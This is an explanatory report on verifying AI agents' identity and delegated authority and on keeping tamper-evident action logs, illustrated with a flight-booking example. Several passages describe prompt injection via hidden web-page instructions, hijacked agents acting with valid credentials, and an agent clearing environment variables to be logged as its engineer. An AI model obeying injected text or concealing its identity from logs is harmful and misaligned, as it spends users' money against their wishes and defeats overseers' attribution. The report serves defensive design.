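In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) also borrows from company law, but would let operators choose among three levels of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration creates a new kind of legal object with defined attributes, and offers legal protections to encourage operators to join. Full registration also requires a surety bond to set money aside for claims, and a software-readable legal agreement, called a Ricardian contract, for resolving disputes.

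A basic entry might tell the household which registered agent to complain about, while full registration would also provide a fund and a procedure. Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need, and insurance in turn to encourage registration, without a government mandate. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration is enough, since some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Most identities registered under ERC-8004 never became active agents, which suggests that cheap basic registration can fill a registry with unused entries. This is less of a concern with full registration, because people seldom post a bond for an agent they don't intend to run.

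Werbach would put the register on a blockchain. The A-corp proposal would not, because it is meant to let governments connect AIs with known owners, and it describes ordinary databases and permission systems as sufficient. China's internet regulator has also called for a central platform, where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

An international scientific meeting on AI safety, which Singapore convened in May 2026, produced a less centralised approach. Its principle of traceable identity calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and non-transferable credentials with a limited scope and lifetime. These should let a counterparty check whom it is dealing with, let investigators attribute an action afterwards, and let someone intervene when an agent malfunctions or causes harm. Intervention is easy to overlook when the debate is about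 blame, and it can require a different identifier. A lasting company number could help the contractor's lawyers months later, but stopping the intrusion in progress would have required an identifier for the running copy.

The principle divides the duties among four groups:

- model developers supply verifiable information about a model's origin and capabilities, and announce material changes to it;
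- agent developers build the systems that issue credentials and carry proof of who authorised the agent;
- operators set identity policies and renew or withdraw credentials as agents change;
- cloud platforms tie credentials to a trusted place of execution, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere.

This division matches how companies build agents, and it creates no new legal person. But tracing the household's agents would require combining records from several companies, and the principle alone doesn't legally oblige any of them to cooperate. A registry offers one place to start looking, though it still depends on the same companies to keep its entries accurate.

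### Copies, short memories and hijacked agents

An operator can copy an agent along with its credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe hundreds of instances using one identity to inflate their numbers in a vote or a reputation system. A human fraudster would have to recruit accomplices, but an agent's operator needs only computing power. Attestation, meaning signed evidence of which software is running and where, makes copying harder, but it doesn't prove that an instance is unique because an operator can reproduce the protected environment on other machines.

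At the top levels of assurance in a draft agent registry at the IETF, the internet standards body, each identity needs its own physical device with the manufacturer's attestation, and each device can back only one identity. Software-only agents can still join at a lower level. The hardware requirement would make it expensive to pose as a thousand independent agents. It would not necessarily show whether one copy of an agent or fifty were using a single device, so the household's investigators would still need instance numbers.

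Memory causes a different problem, because many agents by default keep nothing from one session to the next. If the household's assistant starts afresh each morning, Tuesday's instance doesn't remember what Monday's did, and an account name and a configuration may be all that connects them. A record of past behaviour can still be useful, because the same configuration may go wrong in the same way again. But the new instance can't explain the old one's decision, so investigators have to rely on records made at the time.

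A valid credential is also weak evidence of what an agent will do next. The same model can respond differently to identical requests, and changing its instructions can alter its behaviour further. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The agent may then work for the attacker while its credential still passes every check. Otsuka and colleagues observe that current methods authenticate the "container" but not its content. For the household, a genuine credential on build 3847.20b would prove where the instance came from but not whether MeshBoost's data had hijacked it.

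### When should an update end an identity?

The strictest answer is that any change creates a new agent. One design in Otsuka and colleagues' survey puts a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a file) of the model and its software version into the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. This makes sense for a safety certificate, since nobody has tested the modified model. It works badly for a complaints record, because an operator with a poor record could make a trivial change and start again with a clean one. A hash of the model also misses changes to the agent's instructions or memory, which can matter just as much.

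*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes almost the opposite view. It defines an agent by its stored identity, memory and executable code, and treats the model and harness as replaceable. A personal agent could move from a laptop to a server, switch to another company's model and remain the same agent, provided that someone with the right authority approved the successor. This fits how people use a long-term assistant. But a certificate issued before the switch would then describe an agent whose decisions are now made by a different model.

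A third approach looks at behaviour. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether an agent stays faithful to a declared profile when the model underneath varies, and explicitly separates this from proof of cryptographic identity. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "identity hash":

H(A) = hash(E[B(A)(x)])

Here x is a test input from a standard set, B(A)(x) is a description of how agent A behaves on it, and E is the average over the set. A changed hash would indicate that the agent had drifted from its baseline. But an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when its input changes slightly, and testers can only estimate the average, so their estimate will vary a little between rounds even if the agent hasn't changed. The method needs rounding, or a special hash that gives similar values for similar behaviour, and someone has to decide how much difference counts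 as drift. An impostor that passed the same tests would also look like the original.

A registry's software may apply a different rule of identity from the one the registry announces. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) gives the example of a version field that increases with every edit to a text. Suppose an agent registry declares that small changes to an agent's instructions leave it the same agent, but its complaints system files complaints by version number. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would then separate the agent from all earlier complaints about it. Every record would be accurate, and an ordinary consistency check would not detect the problem.

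Case proposes comparing the two rules directly. An auditor groups the records that should refer to the same thing under the declared rule, then groups them again by how the software treats them. If the software separates even one pair that the declared rule puts together, that proves a mismatch. The test does not count the opposite error, where software merges records that should be separate. Agents need a check for that too, since a shared API key merges several agents into one.

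Much of the disagreement about updates comes from using one identifier for several purposes. Replacing a model shouldn't release an operator from a refund it owes, so the link to the responsible person should survive every update. A certificate should lapse when a change could make its claims false. A fine-tune (further training of the model) or a powerful new tool will usually count as such a change, but a corrected spelling mistake usually won't. An instance number should end with the instance. If the operator copies an agent, each copy needs a new number and a link to its parent, so that both keep their shared history. All this depends on someone noticing the change, and an operator that rents a model over the internet may not know the developer has altered it unless the developer announces it.

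## How can a service check that an agent was given authority to act?

The quickest way to let an agent use an account is to give it the owner's login. If the traveller gives her assistant the password for a booking site, it can buy a ticket with her saved card. The site's records will then show that she logged in and bought business class. If she says an agent did it, the site has no record to check her claim against, so it also can't catch a customer who chose business class himself and later blames an agent.

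NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, reports that giving agents personal and work logins has quickly become common. NIST objects that this undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it afterwards. Payments and the sharing of health records depend on this assurance. A coding agent on a laptop can cause the same problem without being given a password, because it often runs under its user's account and can do whatever the user can.

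A service can't tell from a shared API key which agent is calling, or whether the caller stole the key. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files. Such keys also tend to give access to a whole service and to keep working for a long time.

A login or a key establishes both who is calling (authentication) and what the caller may do (authorization), whereas the replacements establish each separately.

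### A credential for one running copy

Companies had to identify programs long before they had agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of company systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one, far too many for staff to issue passwords by hand. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) automates the job. Engineers call a running program a workload, and an agent instance is one kind of workload. In outline, it gets and uses a credential like this:

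1. The instance starts and asks an identity service for a credential.
2. The identity service checks facts about the process, such as which machine it is on and which software it is running, against what the company has registered.
3. If they match, the service signs a short-lived certificate that names the workload and contains its public key. The instance keeps the matching private key.
4. When the instance contacts another system, it shows the certificate and uses the private key to answer a fresh challenge. A thief who had copied only the certificate couldn't do this.
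5. The instance renews the certificate for as long as it runs. Once it stops, the last certificate soon expires.

A company can therefore give each copy of an agent an identifier that other systems can check without a shared secret. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is extending the approach to programs that work across several systems. But a workload credential contains nothing about the traveller or her budget.

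### Permission with limits

The permission usually comes through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one online service use an account at another. South and colleagues give the example of a calendar service that needs to read a user's itinerary from an airline. Usually, the calendar sends her to the airline's website to log in, then review and approve the access it requests. The airline's authorization server, which issues permissions, then gives the calendar an access token to present each time it requests the itinerary. The calendar never receives her password. The token's scope can let the calendar read the itinerary but not cancel the flight.

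An agent can hold the same kind of token. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes extra fields for agents and gives a sample token for an email assistant. The token identifies the running instance, the model, the model's provider and the user who delegated the task. It lets the assistant read and draft emails and view a calendar, but not send anything, and it expires after 24 hours. An email service could use this token to identify the caller as an agent and refuse an attempt to send.

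Plain access tokens have two weaknesses that matter for agents. The first is that anyone who copies a token can use it, as with an API key. An extension called DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession) ties the token to a private key that the caller must prove it holds. The second is that an ordinary scope is a fixed label, such as "book-flight", which can't specify a price limit. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more specific permissions, such as one economy ticket for no more than 200 euros.

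### The flight, over two handovers

The traveller's assistant doesn't issue tickets itself, so it has to pass the job to a service that does. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, lets a program swap one token for another that the next service will accept. The new token can allow impersonation, where the next service sees only the traveller, or delegation, where it also sees who is acting for her. With delegation, the "sub" field names the traveller and the "act" field names whoever is acting now, with earlier parties nested inside it.

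Suppose for the moment that the assistant's operator, the booking agency and the airline all trust one authorization server. The assistant starts with this token, simplified here:

```
sub:      traveller
act:      assistant, copy 17
use at:   booking agency
may:      search flights; book one flight to Lisbon
limits:   economy, at most 200 euros
expires:  15:30
```

At the first handover, the assistant presents the token to the agency's agent. The agency charges a fee of 15 euros, so its agent exchanges the token for one that lets the airline charge up to 185:

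```
sub:      traveller
act:      agency's agent
            act: assistant, copy 17
use at:   airline
may:      book one flight to Lisbon
limits:   economy, at most 185 euros
expires:  15:20
```

At the second handover, the airline's agent has found a seat for 162 euros and needs a token for the airline's ticketing system:

```
sub:      traveller
act:      airline's agent
            act: agency's agent
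              act: assistant, copy 17
use at:   airline's ticketing system
may:      issue one ticket for the 09:40 to Lisbon
limits:   economy, 162 euros
expires:  15:10
```

The authority narrows with each handover. The right to search disappears after the first, and the right to book any flight to Lisbon becomes a right to book one seat at one price. The ticketing system would refuse to issue a business-class ticket on the third token. If the first token had included the economy limit but the second had not, an investigator with both tokens would know to question the agency.

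The token-exchange standard allows all this but doesn't guarantee it. Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that narrowing often depends on the policy of whoever issues the new token. The ticketing system can't determine from the third token that the first had a limit of 200 euros. The list of earlier parties is also weak evidence because, according to an IETF draft on actor chains, current standards treat those parties as "informational only" and provide no cryptographic proof of the path the authority took. The ticketing system therefore has to rely on the issuer's claim that copy 17 was involved.

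Engineers are working on fixes. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six sets of rules for extending and checking the chain. Some show the next service every party in the chain, while others show it only some of the parties or just the current one. The choice matters commercially because an agency may not want an airline to learn which assistants send the agency customers.

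### Companies that share no authority

For simplicity, the example assumed a single authorization server. The traveller's login provider, the agency and the airline would normally each run their own, and each would have to decide whether to accept tokens signed by the others.

Reece divides this problem into two steps. The airline has to obtain the agency's public key, which software can do automatically if the agency publishes it in a standard location. The airline also has to confirm that the key belongs to the real agency rather than an impostor. No protocol can remove this second step, because somebody has to connect the key to an actual company. But the airline needs to do this once per company, so the extra work matters most between strangers who deal with each other only once.

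Cancelled permissions are also hard to handle. The airline could ask the traveller's provider about every token before accepting it, but this would slow each sale, stop sales whenever the provider was down, and show the provider everywhere she shopped. Reece proposes that the airline instead check tokens against a stored list of cancellations and refuse them if the list is too old. But if the airline accepts lists up to an hour old, it may sell a ticket using a permission she withdrew 50 minutes earlier. That risk may be acceptable for a flight to Lisbon but not for a transfer of her savings.

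Services can also check the wrong permission. Suppose the agency's agent is allowed to change bookings, and an attacker's assistant asks it to change the traveller's booking. If the airline checks only the agent's permission, the attacker succeeds. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Giving every agent all its user's rights would prevent this, but a hijacked agent could then do anything its user could. Under Reece's proposal, the airline would allow a change only if the agent is allowed to make that kind of change and the person it acts for is entitled to that particular booking.

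According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism does all of this across organisations. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one handover well but not a chain of them. These findings fit the narrower claim that agents can work well inside firms but run into trouble between parties with no existing relationship, although neither source measured how many deals fail for this reason. An agency and an airline that already have a contract could quickly agree on a shared server. The gap is a bigger problem for an agent trying to book a room at a small Lisbon hotel it has never dealt with.

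There are many proposals for checking an agent's authority. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing specifications supply building blocks but no consistent way to represent delegated parties across different kinds of token. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, tried to map the field in December and found two independently developed proposals with the same name, AAuth. One is contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, and the other would extend OAuth. A third effort, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), is under way in the WIMSE group. In April, Otsuka and colleagues had described it as an individual submission that combined existing standards and whose security sections had not yet been written. A company that builds for one of these proposals now runs the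 same risk as Walmart's suppliers, who bought radio tags before the standards had settled.

### Signed web requests

A website can recognise an agent's operator with a much simpler system than this. Today most programs identify themselves with a line of text, such as "GPTBot", that any other program can copy. HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 IETF standard, allows a stronger check, and the IETF's Web Bot Auth group is adapting it for bots and agents.

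The operator publishes a public key at an address on its own domain. Its agent uses the matching private key to sign parts of each request, including the name of the website and an expiry time. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. Someone who copies the request cannot use it at another website, or at the same one after it expires.

The check tells the hotel in Lisbon that the request came from someone who holds a particular operator's key. It doesn't tell the hotel which customer the agent is working for or whether she agreed to pay. A domain name is also cheap, so the signature is worth most when the hotel already has some reason to trust the operator. (Whether a website should turn away agents that don't sign is a separate dispute.)

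NIST acknowledges that companies have little control over the identity of agents that consumers run, and may struggle to tell these agents from humans. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials for agents that would link to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep giving agents their passwords unless the secure method is also easy to use.

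### A delegation that the user signs

South and colleagues propose three tokens that let a service verify whom an agent acts for. The first comes from an ordinary login and identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and known limitations. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs.

The user first logs in to an identity provider, the kind of service behind "sign in with" buttons. She or the company that supplies the agent then registers the agent there. She then signs a delegation token, which contains references to the login and registration records, such as their hashes. If an attacker attaches her permission to a different agent, the mismatch will show. The token also gives an expiry time or an address where services can check whether she has cancelled it, and it can include a summary of the agent's goal.

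A description of an agent's limitations can matter as much as its permissions. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a doctor can and gives it everything, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had been told that the agent couldn't process video, it could have requested that a human review the assessment.

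South and colleagues don't trust a language model to enforce instructions written in plain language, because terms such as "sensitive data" are too vague and attackers can manipulate the model. They propose that a model translate the instructions into formal rules, which the user corrects and approves and conventional software enforces. For example, if a user writes that the agent can edit one project's folders but must stay out of the financial ones, the model would turn this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders.

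For the flight, the model might translate "cheap" as "economy, at most 200 euros", and the traveller would approve or change this before anyone spent money. The agency could then hardly argue that a 640-euro ticket was cheap. This works less well for tasks than for resources, since it is easier to list folders than to define a good holiday. The proposal is also untested. South and colleagues leave to future work how reliably models would translate such instructions, and they acknowledge that people who see too many approval requests may stop reading them.

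### NIST's project

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues describe a possible NIST project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. The candidate standards include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM, which organisations use to create and remove accounts across many systems. They also ask the public whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how a company can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how anyone can trace an action back to the human who authorised it.

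The three suggested uses were office work, security analysis and software development, all inside a company. The paper left external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial effort, though later rounds could include them. The project is therefore starting where control is easiest, and its initial scope would not cover the flight to Lisbon.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Two industry coalitions asked for records that clearly separate what the human intended from what the agent did (comments summarised by Kotz in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). With such records, an investigator could tell whether a traveller asked for business class or the agent chose it.

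A separate NIST request about agent security drew similar answers. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those who wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Respondents also agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Okta sells identity management and GoDaddy sells domain names, so their support is weak evidence that agents can't be widely deployed without such products.

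NIST has since published several pieces but no tested design. In its August post, it argued that most of the problems are old and that companies should start with the standards they already have. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and in October it published a second post in its series on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). It has also released a summary of the comments. NCCoE is taking feedback on a rolling basis through the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence). In November, Galluzzo still described the demonstration project as planned.

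The US government has the same problem with its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

### Telling an engineer from her agent

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) solves a small part of the problem for a common case, in which a person and a coding agent use the same laptop to reach the same cloud account. Steele built a demonstration on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, that distinguishes the agent's actions from the person's. AWS's CloudTrail log would otherwise attribute both to the person.

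Steele replaced the program on the laptop that fetches AWS credentials. The new program checks environment variables, which are settings a program receives from the one that started it, because coding agents leave their names and session IDs there. Claude Code, for example, sets CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID. The program passes what it finds to an identity provider that Steele also built, which puts the details into a signed token. A new AWS feature then copies them into the log. An agent could try to send the provider a false report, but macOS 27 lets the provider verify that a report came from an unaltered copy of Steele's program.

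The sample log entry records the user ("aidan"), the agent ("amp"), the agent's session and the laptop's serial number. If an agent deletes a storage folder, an administrator can find the session in which it happened. The company can also let engineers open a file themselves while refusing the same request from their agents.

The method depends on agents not hiding what they are. An agent that cleared the variables before starting the program could pass for the engineer, and the log would attribute its actions to her. Steele acknowledges this and offers the tool to improve operations, not to lock down laptops. He also says that AI wrote all the code and that he hasn't reviewed it closely. Even so, the tool adds a good deal to a log that previously named only the engineer. The method also relies on one company controlling the laptop, the identity provider and the cloud account, whereas the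 airline controls nothing on the traveller's side.

### A genuine credential in a misled agent

Suppose every check in the flight case works. While comparing fares, the assistant reads a web page where someone has hidden an instruction to book through a particular reseller. It buys a non-refundable economy seat from that reseller for 199 euros. All the signatures are genuine and the price is within the limit, so the records show a purchase that the traveller authorised.

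A credential can limit what an agent may do but can't stop it from misusing the authority it has, so Reece leaves such misuse out of scope. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies, describes compromised agents that approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs.

Narrow permissions still reduce the damage. South and colleagues argue that formal limits hold even when an attacker has tricked the model, because the model doesn't enforce them. The hidden instruction could cost the traveller up to 200 euros, but it could not make the agent buy a business-class ticket.

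The limit works only if the agent has no other way to access the account. If the assistant's browser is still logged in to her booking account, a hijacked assistant can ignore its token and pay with the saved card. Reece treats this as a separate failure, because a valid token then does not show how the agent got access. The company would need to keep personal logins away from the agent, and the booking site would need to refuse agents that use one.

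For expensive or irreversible actions, a service can also ask a person to approve each one. Reece would tie each approval to the exact details and let the service rely on it only once, so that nobody could reuse the traveller's approval of a 162-euro economy seat for a business-class one. Payment companies' signed mandates use a similar idea. But the approval proves only what the system committed to showing her, and she may not have understood it. NIST compares constant requests from agents to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim accepts one. A traveller who clicks "allow" forty times a day will probably approve the reseller's ticket too, and the record will name her as the person who authorised it.

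## What must an action log contain, and how can tampering be detected?

A token can show that the traveller's assistant had permission to spend 200 euros on an economy seat, but a log is needed to show whether the agency's agent kept to that limit. Three companies handled the booking and each would rather blame another, so the log also has to be credible to someone who trusts none of them.

### Four records of one booking

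In Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, the traveller's app records what she asked for and approved, and each agent records what it did and what authority it passed on. The services that agents call also keep records. These are useful for checking the agents' records, because a service records the request as it arrived, which may differ from what the agent recorded.

Suppose the agency's agent raised the limit from 200 euros to 700 when it contacted the airline, and nothing at the airline caught the change. In simplified form, the booking might leave these four records, one of each type in the draft:

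```
type:       interaction       (recorded by the traveller's app)
event:      int-1
trace:      lisbon-42
time:       15:00
from, to:   traveller, assistant (copy 17)
content:    book a cheap flight to Lisbon

type:       authorization transition   (recorded by the traveller's app)
event:      auth-1
trace:      lisbon-42
parent:     int-1
time:       15:01
before:     search flights
after:      search flights; book one, economy, at most 200 euros
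trigger:    traveller's approval

type:       delegation        (recorded by the assistant)
event:      del-1
trace:      lisbon-42
parent:     auth-1
time:       15:02
from, to:   assistant (copy 17), agency's agent
scope:      book one flight to Lisbon
limits:     economy, at most 200 euros; expires 15:30

type:       action            (recorded by the airline's ticketing system)
event:      act-1
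trace:      lisbon-42
parent:     del-2
time:       15:06
actor:      airline's agent, for the traveller
action:     issue one business-class ticket, 640 euros
chain:      traveller > assistant > agency's agent > airline's agent
authority:  any class, at most 700 euros
```

(The draft's own field names are placeholders, and it has no sample interaction record yet.)

The trace identifier, lisbon-42, is the same in every record. Each party passes it on in a web request header or inside the access token, so the companies don't need to share a database. Programmers already use similar identifiers to debug websites, but the existing format would need extra fields for identity, delegation and permissions.

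The parent field points to the event that led to this one. An auditor who starts from the ticket finds a limit of 700 euros and a parent, del-2, which is the agency's record of what it told the airline. If the agency hands over del-2 and it contains 700 euros, the auditor can compare it with the 200 in del-1 and see where the limit changed. If the agency refuses, the auditor still has the assistant's record of sending 200 and the airline's record of receiving 700. The mismatch is evidence that the agency changed the limit, though the agency could reply that the assistant's operator made up del-1 afterwards.

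Changes in permissions need their own records because they happen during a run. People approve things, tokens expire, and an agent may pass on only part of its authority. By replaying the changes in order, an auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. The assistant could only search at 15:00 and was allowed to book by 15:02, so a booking thirty seconds after 15:00 would have been unauthorised.

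Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft isn't entirely consistent about who should keep the records. They say accountability requires an independent auditing service, because an agent that records itself can't prove anything to a third party on its own. But they also let each agent run its own store and send its records to the store of whichever agent it is dealing with. They acknowledge that this requires more trust in the operators. The traveller's side would at least have a copy of the agency's record that the agency could not later change.

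The draft also limits the architecture to reconstructing events afterwards and leaves live enforcement out of scope, so the records would not have stopped the 640-euro purchase. It has no remedy for uncooperative services or colluding operators and still lacks a detailed threat analysis. The record formats and headers are only proposed work items.

In May 2026, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting to discuss whether to form a new working group. She expected about 100 people and listed a data model for the records as the only entirely new piece; the rest would extend existing standards. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) confirms that a session took place at the IETF's November meeting in San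 Francisco. Such sessions don't adopt drafts, and the IETF's agenda for this one barred presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter.

### When is a log good enough?

Records of the right types can still be useless. A delegation record might name the two agents and give the time but leave out the price limit, the one detail the traveller needs. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

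| Condition | What the auditor has to establish | How the agency's log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | It mentions a call to the airline but not the limit in it |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | It leaves out an earlier request that the airline refused |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Which parties were responsible | It names the agency's agent but not the assistant that called it |
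| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Staff can edit the database without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues attach measurements to each condition, often in pairs because a single number can be misleading. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of the necessary details that the log keeps for those actions. An agency that logs all forty of its calls to airlines, but records only that each call happened, has 100% coverage and almost no fidelity. A log that covers nine out of ten phases of a run may be missing one step or a thousand, so they also measure how much is missing.

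Retries are especially easy to lose. Suppose the airline turned down the agency's first request because economy was full, and the agent tried again with a higher limit. If the log contains only the second request, the business-class ticket looks like carelessness rather than a way around a refusal. An auditor also can't tell whether a phase never happened or nobody recorded it, unless perhaps the software marks the start and end of every phase. Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

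Their most practical result concerns missing fields. Take the rule that an agent must get the traveller's approval before every purchase. To check it, an auditor needs the time of the purchase, the time of the approval and something that links the two. If the log has no approval field, the auditor can't tell compliance from violation, whether the log has ten entries or ten million. As a proposition, with F for the set of fields that a rule needs and S for the steps whose records could supply them, it reads:

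If some field in F is missing from the records of every step in S, then the outcome of the rule is ⊥ (undecidable).

Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from what it means for a rule to need a field. But the same field can be essential for one purchase and irrelevant to the next. If the rule requires approval only above 200 euros, a 162-euro ticket complies whatever the approval field would have contained. The converse of the proposition is false, because a log that includes the approval for only one of two purchases isn't missing the field everywhere, yet nobody can check the other purchase. Still, the practical advice is sound. An operator should write down its rules before it designs its log, because no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace anywhere.

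The framework covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "economy, at most 200 euros", and not vague ones such as "a cheap ticket". It also counts a system as auditable once its scores pass thresholds that each operator chooses, and the paper gives no guidance on how high to set them. An operator could therefore declare its system auditable by setting them low.

### What each step depended on

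A chronological log doesn't necessarily show which events depended on which. Suppose the agency's agent downloaded a price list at 15:03, read a message from a reseller at 15:04 and sent a request to the airline at 15:05. From the log alone, an investigator would have to guess whether the request depended on the price list, the message or both. Nian and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary traces.

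Provenance graphs record these dependencies directly. PROV, a standard vocabulary from the web standards body W3C, describes entities (such as the price list), activities (such as choosing a fare) and agents (people, organisations or software). Links between them record, for example, that an activity used an entity or that one agent acted on behalf of another. Souza and colleagues' PROV-AGENT (2025) extends this vocabulary to the prompts, responses and decisions of AI agents in scientific workflows, so that a researcher can trace an error passed from one agent's output to another's input.

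This would help most if the price list proved out of date. The agency could follow the links forward from the list to every booking that had used it, including those of travellers who hadn't complained. The records in Kühlewind and Birkholz's examples are less suited to this because each has a single parent, and the record of a request that drew on both a customer's instructions and a price list needs at least two parents.

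Graphs also suit cases where several agents together produce a result that none would have produced alone. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility in an ordinary handover as a chain and in these cases as part of a network, where a link means that one component's output influenced another's action. But software can usually record only that the price list was in the model's input. It is harder to establish whether the list changed the decision. A graph is also no harder to falsify than a list of events, since whoever stores it can quietly delete a link.

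### A hash chain, worked through

Among the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two protected records against undetected changes. The basic technique is the hash chain. Each entry gets a hash, or fingerprint, calculated from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, h_i is its hash, and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a toy function that offers no security. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from h_0 = 1, and each record is an amount in euros from the agency's log.

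| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash if the agency changes the first record to 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limit received from the assistant: 200 | 231 | 731 |
| 2 | Limit sent to the airline: 700 | 882 | 430 |
| 3 | Price of the ticket: 640 | 66 | 12 |

For the second entry, for example, 31 × 231 + 700 = 7,861, which leaves a remainder of 882.

Suppose the agency wants to pretend that the traveller had allowed 700 euros. If it changes the first record and leaves the hashes alone, an auditor who recalculates the first hash gets 731 instead of the stored 231. Correcting that hash makes the second one wrong, and correcting the second makes the third wrong. The auditor would also notice if the agency removed the second record, because the hash of the ticket entry would then have to be 822, not the stored 66.

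The chain can't reveal events that the agency never recorded. If its software had never logged the request to the airline, the log would contain two entries, end in 822 and pass every check. The chain also doesn't protect the end of the log. The agency could delete the third record and its hash, leaving a valid chain that ends in 882 and has no record of the ticket.

It could also recalculate all the hashes. The right-hand column of the table is a valid chain in which the traveller allowed 700 euros, and a computer can produce one in moments. Only someone who had kept the original final hash, 66, could tell that the new one, 12, was wrong.

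### Signatures and transparency logs

If the agency signs each entry, an outsider can't forge one, and the agency can't easily disown a real one. But the agency can rewrite its chain and sign the new version, because it has the key. Nian and colleagues point out that signing late is weaker still, since a signature added on Friday can't show that nobody edited the record on Thursday.

They rank the integrity of a log from 0 (no protection) through append-only and hash-chained to 3 (signed). The scale has no level for a copy outside the operator's control, which is what the traveller needs most when the operator is the suspect. If the agency had sent her assistant the signed hash 66 on the day of the booking and later produced a signed log that ended in 12, the two signatures together would prove that it had changed the log.

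A transparency log, an append-only register preferably run by someone else, does this for many parties at once. The agency submits a signed record, or only its hash if the contents are private, and gets a receipt that proves the record existed at that time. Certificate Transparency already works this way for billions of the certificates behind HTTPS. Kühlewind and Birkholz want operators to register consequential records before the records leave the system that made them, or as soon as the network allows.

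To check an entry in a hash chain, an auditor may have to recalculate everything that comes after it. Transparency logs avoid this with a Merkle tree. With four records, the steps are:

1. Hash each record, giving a, b, c and d.
2. Hash them in pairs, giving H(a, b) and H(c, d).
3. Hash the pair of results, giving a single root that depends on all four records.

To prove that the third record is in the log, the register supplies d and H(a, b). The auditor calculates c from the record, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and checks that the final hash matches the published root. A log of four records needs two hashes for this proof, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a million records need about 20, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A similar proof shows that today's log begins with yesterday's, unchanged, so the auditor can detect whether records were deleted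 from the end or the history was rebuilt.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a log of this kind for agents on a personal computer. Agents submit their actions to a small trusted program, which checks and records them. A proof from a log of 10,000 entries contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, and recording an action took about 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds. In one test, Zhang recorded five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The altered record no longer matched its hash, and the proof failed. Zhang is an independent researcher who tested his own system. Its current code slows down so much as the log grows that a trial with 100,000 entries was impractical.

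Someone with full control of the computer can still defeat PunkGo by stopping the program, editing the database and rebuilding the whole tree, just as the agency could rebuild its chain. Zhang proposes regularly publishing the roots outside the machine, which PunkGo does not yet do. Publishing them in one place may not be enough, because a dishonest operator of that register could show the traveller one history and the agency another. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using several registers and checking that they agree.

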